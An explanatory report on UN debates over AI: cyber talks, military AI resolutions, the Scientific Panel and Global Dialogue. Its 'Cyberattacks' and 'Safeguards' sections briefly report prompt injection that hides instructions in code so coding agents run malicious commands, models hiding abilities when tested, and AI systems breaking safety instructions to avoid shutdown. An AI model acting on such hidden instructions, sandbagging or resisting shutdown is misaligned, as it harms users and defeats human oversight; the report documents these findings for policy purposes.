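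Some states raised issues close to military AI. Australia said AI was making it easier for malicious actors to plan physical strikes and select targets. Brazil argued that deepfakes which gravely harmed civilians in an armed conflict would violate humanitarian law. Iran accused the United States and Israel of combined cyber and physical attacks on its telecommunications, data centres and AI infrastructure in February 2026. A war of that kind is difficult to discuss in separate forums for AI, cyber operations and conventional force.

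### AI in the thematic groups

Several states wanted the first thematic group to take up AI in December. South Africa proposed AI-driven threats as a priority, and Italy suggested discussing the link between AI and cybersecurity. Singapore wanted the group to look at AI as a threat, as a tool and as a target that needs defending. Thailand proposed AI security as a subject for capacity-building, according to the UN transcript of the opening meeting.

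China objected to the possibility that the chair would pick the topics with the most support, arguing that this would turn consensus into a kind of voting. It said states should either agree on the topics or be free to raise whatever they considered important. Iran wanted the mechanism to deal with threats that states had already identified before it expanded into new areas.

Delegations will still be able to discuss AI at the first group's December meeting, because the planned topics cover emerging threats and new technology. They could discuss, for instance, how a hospital should prepare for AI-assisted ransomware. Rules for AI developers would be much harder to fit under those topics.

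### UNIDIR's support, study and funders

The working group relied on UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs for substantive support. They and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, also helped with the March 2025 simulation exercises. At the exercises, diplomats and technical officials practised using the Points of Contact Directory and learned how their roles differ in an incident.

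UNIDIR's 2026 study of the working group is the fullest account of how the debate on AI developed. Its researchers gathered about two million words of material, including states' interventions and working papers, 912 written statements and more than 279 hours of recordings. They sorted it by agenda item, then coded it for recurring themes, partly by hand and partly with software including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's NotebookLM. They checked the findings against the original material, and seven outside reviewers commented on the drafts.

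The study concludes that the shift to discussing the consequences of attacks helped states make progress when they could not agree on who was responsible. On AI, it finds that delegations moved from general worries about the future to specific mechanisms, such as automated malware and attacks on AI systems. It also finds that they came to treat AI less as a separate danger and more as something that amplifies other threats.

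The researchers ranked themes by matching statements against lists of keywords, which shows how often states raised a subject but not whether they agreed about it. They may also have missed remarks that delegations made under a different agenda item. The timeline misdates the last two sessions, placing them in March and late July 2025, whereas the working group's own report gives February and early July. The footnotes identify the state, session and meeting for most claims, so readers can check those claims against the recordings.

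Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft fund the UNIDIR programme that produced the study. All four governments took part in the negotiations, and Microsoft sells both AI and security products. UNIDIR's other AI work also overlaps with these funders' interests. In 2024 it launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics with Microsoft to discuss military and security uses of AI. It also publishes guidance for governments drafting national strategies on military AI, and the Netherlands is a leading sponsor of Assembly resolutions on that subject.

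This is a reason for caution, particularly about which subjects UNIDIR chooses to study and which company's interests are represented at its meetings. The study shows less sign of bias in how it reports positions, since it sets out the objections of China, Russia and Nicaragua's group and notes where Western proposals failed. China, which does not fund the programme, also treated UNIDIR as a useful authority in July 2026, when it said it hoped the institute would explain the working group's past practice to new delegates.

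### The resolutions on military AI

Armed forces can use AI in weapons, but also to analyse intelligence, plan operations, manage supplies and recommend targets. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted international summits on the responsible military use of AI in 2023 and 2024, and then brought the subject to the First Committee.

The General Assembly adopted a first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirms that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. His 2025 report recommended a dedicated process open to all states. Russia prefers to keep the subject in the existing expert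 talks on autonomous weapons, and it made a similar argument in the working group in 2023.

The General Assembly followed with resolution 80/58 in 2025, adopted by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions. It continued the discussion through an informal exchange in Geneva, set for June 2026. Governments can use the exchange to compare their policies with the help of outside experts, but it cannot create obligations. States would have to decide separately to set up any standing process.

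The United States supported the first resolution but voted against the second. Under President Biden, it had promoted its own voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, which dozens of countries endorsed. The Trump administration was much more hostile to UN involvement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Resolution 80/58 moved the UN towards regular talks on the subject but did not create centralised control. Overall support rose by eight votes despite the American reversal.

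Resolution 80/23, also from 2025, was much more divisive, passing by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. It concerns the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems. A false warning could leave a leader only minutes to decide, and an AI system that misread sensor data could make such a warning more likely or more convincing.

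Nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, voted against the resolution, even though some of them accept its central principle that humans should control decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves to that principle in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024. The resolution's wider scope probably explains much of the resistance. States that promise to leave launch decisions to humans can still use AI in early warning and intelligence analysis, but a standard for the whole command system would restrict those uses. Nuclear powers also keep these systems secret and are reluctant to accept conditions set by the Assembly, where most members have no nuclear weapons and many want them abolished.

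### Autonomous weapons

A separate expert group in Geneva has discussed weapons that select and attack targets without further human action since 2017. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its current mandate is to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it should be a treaty, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

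The group works by consensus, and its slow progress led supporters of a treaty to turn to the Assembly as well. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. The consultations took place in May 2025, included states that had not joined the convention, and gave more attention to human rights and ethics.

The review conference also decides by consensus, so a single military power can stop it from opening treaty negotiations. Supporters could start negotiations through the Assembly by majority vote, as Russia did with the cybercrime convention in 2019. But a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries with the most advanced weapons programmes could stay out.

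## The Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, 2024 to 2026

While the First Committee voted on military AI, governments were setting up two UN bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and other participants. Neither body can make rules. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, and by December 2026 the Panel had published a preliminary report and the Dialogue had met once.

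### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

Secretary-General António Guterres announced an advisory body on AI on 26 October 2023. It had 39 experts, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims for digital technology. The Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future.

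States still had to settle who would sit on the panel and what the dialogue could produce. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, which took several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. The second revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the words "non-military domain" in describing the Compact. The third revision, also published in June, stated that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July the text also limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, and the final resolution kept that wording. The final text rules out the Panel turning to military uses later, which a resolution that merely focused on civilian AI might have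 allowed.

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, after handling the text directly in plenary rather than in a main committee. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted strong capacity-building and a meaningful part in AI governance. The EU had prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and a role in the Dialogue for participants outside government, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

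### Who sits on the Panel and what it may say

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members of the Scientific Panel serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He must weigh expertise, range of disciplines, geography, gender and countries' differing levels of technological development. He gives "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate but doesn't have to choose them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

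Governments therefore have less control over this Panel than they had over the expert groups on ICT security, whose members they nominated themselves.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them after appointment. The resolution doesn't specify which conflicts would disqualify someone, when a member should stand aside, or whether the public may see the disclosures.

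The Panel produces one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It synthesises existing research, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it can report how often attackers manage to hijack AI coding tools, but it should not tell governments to license those tools. Its two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, may brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

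### What the Dialogue can produce

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alongside an existing UN conference, and alternates between Geneva and New York. Each session includes the presentation of the Panel's report, thematic discussions and a segment for senior government representatives. Possible subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of different countries' rules.

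The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The summary is their own, so states don't have to agree on its wording, and it binds no one.

The 2027 session is more ambitious, as its Co-Chairs will hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Any understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms. The Global Mechanism on ICT security, by contrast, is permanent.

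Funding is another weakness. The UN Secretariat has to support both bodies from existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose.

### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people applied or were put forward for the Panel. When Guterres's list of 40 reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote.

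The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. Six months earlier, the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without asking for a vote. The list of Panel members included two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, The Republic reported.

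When Guterres announced the proposed members earlier that month, before the vote, he said the Panel would provide "what's been missing – rigorous, independent scientific insight", a line the UN quotes on the Panel's page. That does not address the objection about the UN's mandate. Neither the Panel nor the Global Dialogue has any power to regulate, so the American complaint on that point is weak. Whether the UN should work on AI at all is a political judgement, but the American list of core missions left out economic and social cooperation, which the UN Charter also assigns to the organisation.

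Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. It said he had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that these raised a possible conflict of interest. The United Kingdom urged members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

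### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, as its Co-Chairs. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.

The central finding of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The report cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

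More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but few countries build it. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, so those companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

The Panel discusses AI's benefits at length, along with the conditions they depend on. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and the screening saved the sight of thousands because a care network already existed to treat them. The evidence on jobs conflicts. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect.

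#### Cyberattacks

Like many delegations in the security talks, the Panel regards AI as useful to both attackers and defenders. It describes tests in the spring of 2026 in which preview models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine with two malformed packets. Another was in FFmpeg, which processes video, in code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

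Firefox developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 in a normal month of 2025. On CyberGym, a benchmark that requires AI agents to reproduce known flaws in real software, the top score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

AI systems are also targets. Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands by hiding instructions in documentation and code that the agents read. The highest success rate was 84% of attempts.

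These tests are strong evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence of how often criminals succeed in using them. Developers also restricted the most capable models to selected organisations, so most governments could not check the results themselves. Still, the Panel gives diplomats in the security talks much more material on AI than the single cautious paragraph in the working group's final report.

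#### Safeguards

The Panel warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Part of the problem is that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. A model may score well on a public test because it memorised the answers during training. It may also detect that it is being tested and hide a dangerous ability. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

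Open-weight models are even harder to control, because anyone can download their trained parameters and remove the safeguards. The developer then has almost no means of stopping misuse. The Panel also finds that safeguards work less well in languages with little training data than in English. For instance, a filter built around American fraud may miss a mobile money scam in an East African language.

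The responses it discusses include tests that put models in realistic working environments, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and the reporting of incidents after release. All three depend partly on access that companies control.

The Panel sometimes goes beyond describing evidence. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and describes AI agents as a change that "demands action". Neither statement specifies which law governments should pass, but critics could fairly call both policy advice.

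### How the Panel differs from the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an older assessment started by the governments at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the edition published in February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report's advisory panel has one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

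The Safety Report covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. The UN Panel also has to assess opportunities and social effects, and its preliminary report discusses specialised tools for medicine and farming. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, and the Panel must present its findings at a meeting open to every government, while there is no comparable requirement to present the Safety Report to the UN.

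The Panel's report and the Safety Report overlap heavily on dangerous capabilities, since both synthesise existing research and they share a chair. The overlap probably helps consistency but makes the Panel less useful as an independent check on the Safety Report. The Panel argues in its report that other assessments are limited by geography, a focus on particular sectors or a lack of continuity. The last criticism applies poorly to the Safety Report, which is a recurring series.

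### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, alongside AI for Good, a summit that the International Telecommunication Union has held since 2017. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it. According to the United Nations (2026), the four themes were the opportunities and effects of AI, the gaps between countries in access to it, its safety and trustworthiness, and human rights.

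Governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals from every UN region made more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. The UN expected more than 30 of the Panel's 40 members in Geneva and scheduled their report for the first day of the meeting. Guterres told reporters beforehand that the meeting would put "every nation at the same table", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

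The session's mandate provided for a Co-Chairs' summary and no negotiated declaration, so the session could not produce commitments, including on security. The programme covered security under the theme on safety and through the Panel's findings on cyberattacks and loss of control. Military AI remained outside the Dialogue's terms, so participants could discuss a criminal gang's use of AI to attack a hospital but not an army's use of the same model.

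That boundary is hard to draw for cyber operations, because different attackers often use the same software and exploit the same flaws. Two weeks later López chaired the first plenary of the Global Mechanism, where states debated AI-enabled attacks as a matter of international security. Resolution 79/325 creates no formal link between the two forums.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The Panel's next annual report is due to inform it, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded.

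### The Russian draft in the Second Committee

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from the UN's press release, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft endorses the UN as a forum for governments to discuss how civilian AI might help development, and addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue.

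Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text. One of its 13 points calls for protecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, presented the draft as a defence of countries that want a digital future without dictates from a few states and corporations. The Russian news site Vesti reports that the draft also opposes any monopoly on AI and calls for wider access for developing countries.

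The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital policy process before substantive discussions there had begun. That process was probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments are supposed to prepare for the review through consultations after the second Dialogue, and a resolution adopted by majority vote beforehand could give one side's wording an advantage.

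Russia replied that its draft did not create duplicate processes. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the United Kingdom said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

The EU opposed this text even though it supports both bodies. The vote mostly shows how quickly agreement breaks down when one camp tries to add its own interpretation to a compromise. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Approving it would not change the terms in resolution 79/325 unless the new text expressly amended them.

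### Duplication and the case for a universal forum

Critics of the UN's role can point to plenty of existing work. The Safety Report already reviews the science of general-purpose AI, the OECD maintains a database of AI incidents, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Each additional meeting also puts more strain on small delegations.

The argument for a universal forum is that most of these efforts exclude most countries. The Panel cites a finding by the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries, mainly developing ones, take no part in major AI governance discussions. Many of these countries want to take part. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022. More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights.

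Wider membership can also improve the science. The Panel has members from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and its report examines how models perform in neglected languages and in places with weak infrastructure. Experts from the main AI-producing countries might treat these as minor problems. There is much less reason for another review of what the newest models can do, and the Panel would add more by concentrating on evidence that others do not collect.

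A universal forum gives its members little influence over the companies that build AI. Most of those companies are in the United States, which opposes the UN's role, and in China. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, still called resolution 79/325 a "timely and substantive step", and it was a reasonable first step. The Dialogue lets governments without an AI industry question those that have one, and it costs far less than a new agency would.

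Even attending is difficult for some of the countries the Dialogue is meant to include. Resolution 79/325 relies on voluntary donors to cover their travel costs. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.
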